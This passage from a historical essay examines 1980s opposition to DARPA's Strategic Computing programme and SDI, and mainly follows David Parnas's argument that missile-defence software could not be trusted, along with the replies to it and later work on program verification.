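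### What the opposition achieved

CPSR did not stop Strategic Computing, and there is little sign that it slowed the programme. Reagan signed the bill that funded it on 8 December 1983, more than a year before the assessment appeared. The report that Newman copied in 1984 announced that funding would nearly double the following year. Later budget losses came from the transfer of work to SDI and from general spending cuts.

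Members of Congress were more worried about Japan than about killer robots. Edward Feigenbaum, an artificial intelligence researcher whom DARPA had long funded, told a House committee in 1983 that reasoning machines were inevitable, and he recommended DARPA as part of the American response to Japan. Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and thought it was far behind, but Cooper cited the Japanese threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted.

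Most researchers accepted funding from Strategic Computing. The money came on top of DARPA's existing computing budget, so nobody had to lose a grant to pay for the programme. Many researchers doubted DARPA's technical claims, but they worried more that the established laboratories would get all the new funds. David Mizell said at a 1985 conference that Strategic Computing was already a success because "we've got the money". By the autumn of 1987 the programme had 153 projects at 91 institutions. When DARPA asked for new computer designs that April, it received 38 responses, and seven of the ten institutions that won contracts were universities.

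These numbers matter because CPSR's argument was about what individual researchers should do. Finn and DuPont note that some computer scientists refused military funding, but DARPA had plenty of applicants.

CPSR's hostility may have helped DARPA. Roland and Shiman write that it raised the programme's credibility in the Pentagon. Their source is a 1994 interview with Lynn Conway, so the claim rests on one participant's memory of events about ten years earlier. It is still plausible, because Cooper needed generals and admirals to believe that a computer research programme would be useful in war, and critics who said that it would produce killer robots supported that belief.

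Concern about the programme faded as it and SDI went separate ways. Some critics persisted. Jacky's chapter and another article by Weizenbaum came out in 1987, after the smart weapons project had begun. In 1989 Squires drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing without the military tone of the first, but DARPA never released it. Roland and Shiman connect the change of tone with the end of the Cold War and give CPSR no credit for it.

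Finn and DuPont rate CPSR's influence much more highly, but they are writing about the computing profession rather than one DARPA programme. They argue that the group often led the development of responsible computing and has seldom received credit for it. CPSR lasted for more than thirty years, and key members later founded influential organisations for internet privacy. By then, however, the group had largely moved from weapons to civil liberties, so its later success is weak evidence that its case against autonomous weapons had persuaded anyone. Finn and DuPont do find that when members took up privacy and surveillance, they used the methods of public education and policy work they had developed in opposing SDI and Strategic Computing.

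## Could the software be trusted?

The critics questioned whether a computer should ever decide to fire, and they also doubted that it would work properly. Roland and Shiman conflate two reasons for this doubt. One is that an AI program may fail in a situation its makers did not foresee, even if they wrote every line as they intended. The other is that any very large program contains mistakes, whether or not it uses AI.

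Suppose a naval planning program has rules for attacks by aircraft, submarines and missiles, and the enemy sends a swarm of fishing boats. The program may give bad advice even if it has no bugs. A bug, such as a minus sign typed instead of a plus, may make the program put a submarine on the wrong side of the fleet even in a situation that everybody foresaw. Testing may find the bug, but it won't reveal a kind of attack that no tester has imagined.

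### AI and the unexpected

Ornstein and Winograd's complaint that computers were unreliable and unpredictable is too broad, since a program that adds up a payroll is quite predictable, but it is more convincing when applied to expert systems. An expert system is competent only in the cases its rules cover, and it may go on producing answers outside them.

Military software would have needed far more rules than researchers were used to. According to the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to answer, while a life-or-death task would need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second.

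Two members of the task force that wrote that report, Robert Everett and Frederick Brooks, thought DARPA was promising too much. Everett was president of MITRE, which did systems engineering for the military, and had helped develop SAGE, the air defence network. Brooks had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers and written *The Mythical Man-Month*, a famous book on managing software projects.

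Everett wrote in March 1984 that the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. SAGE had tracked over 100 aircraft with fewer than 100,000 instructions a second, a hundred-thousandth of the speed DARPA wanted for its naval planning system. He thought it "unreasonable and dangerous" to suggest that AI might solve problems that people did not understand.

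Brooks agreed with him in a letter that May. The task force had found only two or three expert systems in operational use. Brooks saw no credible way to get from existing machine vision to a useful driverless vehicle, and he thought a commander's mind should be the last thing to automate. But he supported the pilot's associate, provided DARPA put a modest version into real aircraft early and improved it from experience.

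Everett and Brooks wanted the armed forces to get more out of computers, although their complaints sound like CPSR's. Everett wrote that useful autonomous aircraft already existed and that the military could make much more use of them. He also wanted machines to replace support staff, beginning with the least expert and most numerous. One of CPSR's main objections to Strategic Computing was that it used military applications to drive research, but Brooks approved of this. He feared that the programme would waste a generation of young scientists on problems that were not ready to be solved.

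Their doubts about AI are more credible because they did not object to its military purpose. But Roland and Shiman point out that the doubts appeared deep inside a generally favourable report, after the programme had begun. Roland and Shiman also credit Brooks with foresight for recommending small, powerful microcomputers, a development that Strategic Computing did not anticipate.

### Could a bug launch nuclear weapons?

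Critics raised the objection about large programs mainly against SDI. In Roland and Shiman's summary, the argument was that nobody knew how to write an error-free program complex enough to control a layered defence, so the software would have bugs, which could "launch nuclear weapons" and start a third world war.

This does not fit a system meant to fire interceptors. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by SDIO's computing panel, describes rockets and bullets that would destroy missiles by hitting them, and beam weapons that might follow. None of the space-based weapons it describes could cause damage on the Earth's surface. A bug could not have launched a nuclear missile unless somebody had connected the defence to the nuclear forces.

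Software errors also posed a less direct danger. The panel expected that the defence's sensors might serve the offensive forces too, for example by warning of an attack. An error could then have caused a false alarm, and people in charge of nuclear missiles might have acted on it. The panel answered that a warning would not trigger an automatic response and might give people more time to decide.

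Some officials shared the fear that Roland and Shiman describe. *Star Wars*, a chapter on the professional responsibility of computer scientists, quotes Edward Wegman, a research official at the Office of Naval Research. He told *Science* in April 1985 that he worried faulty software might "mistakenly set off a nuclear weapon". He also feared that it would make something miss its target. This second worry is closer to the strongest argument against SDI's software, that the defence might fail when the country needed it.

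### Parnas's argument

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, made that argument most fully. He was one of nine scientists whom SDIO had asked to advise, at $1,000 a day, on computing for battle management (tracking missiles and assigning weapons to them). According to *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985), he reached his conclusions after the panel's first meeting and resigned on 28 June 1985. Parnas had helped develop software for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft and did not object to weapons work in general.

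*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays Parnas had sent with his resignation. He began with how software differs from other engineering. If a bridge holds loads of 10 and 20 tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure it will hold 15, because small changes in load have small effects. In software, changing one digit can make the program behave completely differently.

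The software would also have far too many paths to test. For example, 100 independent yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

Ordinary software becomes reliable enough through trial and error. Programmers expect to make mistakes, testers find many of them, and managers release the program once new errors turn up slowly enough. Users then find more. Parnas argued that SDI's designers could not rely on this process, for several reasons.

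Software that aims weapons has to contain assumptions about how to recognise a target, how often to measure its position and how to filter out noise in the sensor data. Those assumptions depend on the characteristics of Soviet warheads and decoys. Nobody could be certain of these before an attack, and the Soviet Union could change some of them on the day.

They also would not know which parts of the defence would survive. Parnas had seen software cope with breakdowns only where designers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack.

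Missile defense software could not be tested realistically. Even a minor change to the software in a military aircraft required extensive tests on the ground and then in flight, under conditions close to battle, and bugs still appeared in combat. Programmers could often fix them in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. But a missile attack might last only 30 minutes, which left no time for such repairs.

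Finally, the software would have to meet strict deadlines, although no one would know how much work it would have to do. Suppose a computer needs two milliseconds to update the track of one object and must update every track once a second. It can then follow at most 500 objects. If the attacker releases 600, the computer must either ignore some of them or fall behind. The designers would have to decide in advance what it should do, without knowing which objects were likely to be warheads.

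Parnas thought better programming methods would help, but not enough. In 1977 two Navy laboratories had asked him to write a second version of an existing Navy program to demonstrate the methods academics recommended. He expected the project to take two to four years, and it was still going in 1985. It had shown that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them. It had also shown that they worked best for people who had built a similar system before, but nobody had built anything like the SDI software.

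He did not expect AI to make up for this. The makers of expert systems added a rule whenever they found a case that the existing rules did not cover, which made the program's behaviour hard to understand or predict. Each new rule also made the program larger, so the objection to large programs applied to expert systems too. SDI also lacked experts to imitate. Parnas doubted that anyone could look at objects in flight and reliably tell warheads from decoys.

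Program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, did not persuade him either. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines that did simple mathematical tasks, whereas a common estimate for SDI was 10 million lines. Long proofs could contain mistakes, especially if only their authors read them. Even a perfect proof would show only that the program met its specification, and nobody knew enough about the attack to write a trustworthy specification.

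Parnas therefore argued that even if the software were good, nobody would have enough reason to believe it. He debated the subject at MIT in 1985. Jacky attended the debate, and CPSR's Boston chapter recorded it. According to Bowyer in *Video Review*, Parnas argued there that SDI would weaken the United States.

Others also raised the problem. Jacky had published an article on it in The Atlantic that June. Lin (1985) took a similar view in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in Scientific American, and thought reliable software for such a defence might be impossible to develop.

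Roland and Shiman do not mention Parnas in their passage on the critics or its notes, and he is not in their index. Their subject is Strategic Computing, so they had no need to cover SDI's software in detail. But without Parnas, the objection appears as a demand for an "error-free" program, and it is easy to answer that the defence need not be perfect. Readers also do not learn that one of the strongest advocates of the objection was a Navy consultant who did not oppose military research in general.

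### The replies

The only reply that Roland and Shiman cite came out six months before Parnas resigned. William Perry, a future secretary of defence, and Duane Adams, a future deputy director of DARPA, wrote it as an appendix to the Defense Science Board report. Roland and Shiman write in a note that the two men "disagreed" with the critics, but Perry and Adams disagreed only in part.

Perry and Adams thought other technologies, such as beam weapons and sensors, would decide whether missile defence was feasible. They also thought a missile defence could do its main job without AI, because programmers would understand tasks such as tracking and weapon assignment well enough to use conventional methods. This answers the objection about AI well, at least as it applied to SDI.

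But they conceded a good deal to the critics about large programs. They called the software "the China Wall of the software world" and said that, with existing tools, it could take as long to build as the wall. They also accepted that nobody would be able to check the deployed system fully, and that its hardware and software would have to be much more reliable than any yet built. They listed the reliability of such a large and complex system among the issues that would decide whether the defence was feasible.

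SDIO first answered Parnas by saying that it was doing research. Commander James Offutt, an SDIO official, told Mohr that existing programming techniques would probably not be reliable enough, but that the panel's task was to explore new ones. He was convinced that computer simulations could provide a realistic test.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had a draft rebuttal in his files that also relied on simulation. According to *Computing for SDI* (1985), no law of computer science prevented a large program from being reliable. Designers could simulate attacks more demanding than a real one and prove parts of the program correct. AT&T's electronic telephone switching program, about 10 million instructions long, had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. A shorter *Statement on SDI* (1985), drafted ten days later, puts that program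 at close to 50 million lines, so the details of the example were evidently uncertain.

The draft is right that there is no such law, but most of Parnas's case was about the particular conditions of a missile attack. Simulation does not remove the difficulty, because a simulator is based on its designers' beliefs about the enemy. If they believe decoys cool faster than warheads, they will probably build that belief into both the simulator and the defence. The software could then pass every test and still fail against a heated decoy.

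The telephone system came up again at a Senate hearing in December 1985. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reports that Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories testified that the network was more reliable than its individual parts and worked well despite occasional failures. Parnas replied that the telephone system had been in heavy use for years and that no enemy was trying to make it fail.

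The panel Parnas had left, which called itself the Eastport Study Group, produced a better reply. It concluded that programmers could write the software using techniques available within several years, but only if SDIO chose the right overall design. It criticised contractors who had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something they could add later.

The panel preferred a decentralised system in which groups of satellites could fight with little central coordination. A missile defence could tolerate some disagreement between its computers, unlike a bank, whose computers must agree about every transaction. Disagreement might lead two satellites to shoot at the same missile, but the panel found that tight coordination to prevent such waste improved performance by only about 20 per cent and made the system harder to test.

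It accepted that no one could test the full defence short of a war. But if the groups were largely independent, engineers could test a few and infer how the rest would perform. The military already reasoned this way about its nuclear missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to do so in war, as long as one failure does not cause another.

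The weakness of this argument is that groups running the same software could all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of 100 groups has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about 10 groups will fail, and the chance of losing all 100 is practically zero. But if the 10 per cent is the chance that a new decoy will fool their shared software, it is also the chance of losing every group at once. Gordon reports that Parnas told the Senate subcommittee his criticisms also applied to decentralised designs.

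Parnas also questioned the panel's judgement, writing that none of its members had built the kind of battle management software SDI needed and that all of them stood to profit if the programme continued. Other people had told him they knew nobody could build the software but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research. His criticisms are a reason to read the panel's report carefully, but they do not show that the decentralised design was wrong.

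The two sides also judged SDI by different standards. Parnas took Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete literally. The Eastport Study Group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. Both could be right, because Soviet leaders might hesitate to attack even if the defence was unreliable, but an American president would be unwise to give up nuclear missiles without being sure that it would work.

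### Program verification since 1985

One of Parnas's premises is now out of date. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and verifying it took about 20 person-years. CompCert, which translates programs written in C into machine instructions, also has a machine-checked proof.

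These examples weaken Parnas's claim that proofs are practical only for very small programs with simple mathematical tasks. His worry about long proofs that nobody reads is also less serious, because a computer can check every step. But seL4 is less than a thousandth of the size commonly estimated for SDI's software.

Someone must still specify what the software should do. People can do this for an operating system or a compiler without knowing anything about an enemy. CompCert, for example, should produce machine instructions that behave as the original program does. Proofs that software meets such specifications could remove many bugs from a missile defence system. But to prove that the system would shoot at warheads and ignore decoys, someone would first have to define the difference, and the enemy could design decoys that did not fit the definition. A proof that the software would always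 meet its deadlines would need a limit on the number of objects to track, and the attacker would decide how many to send.
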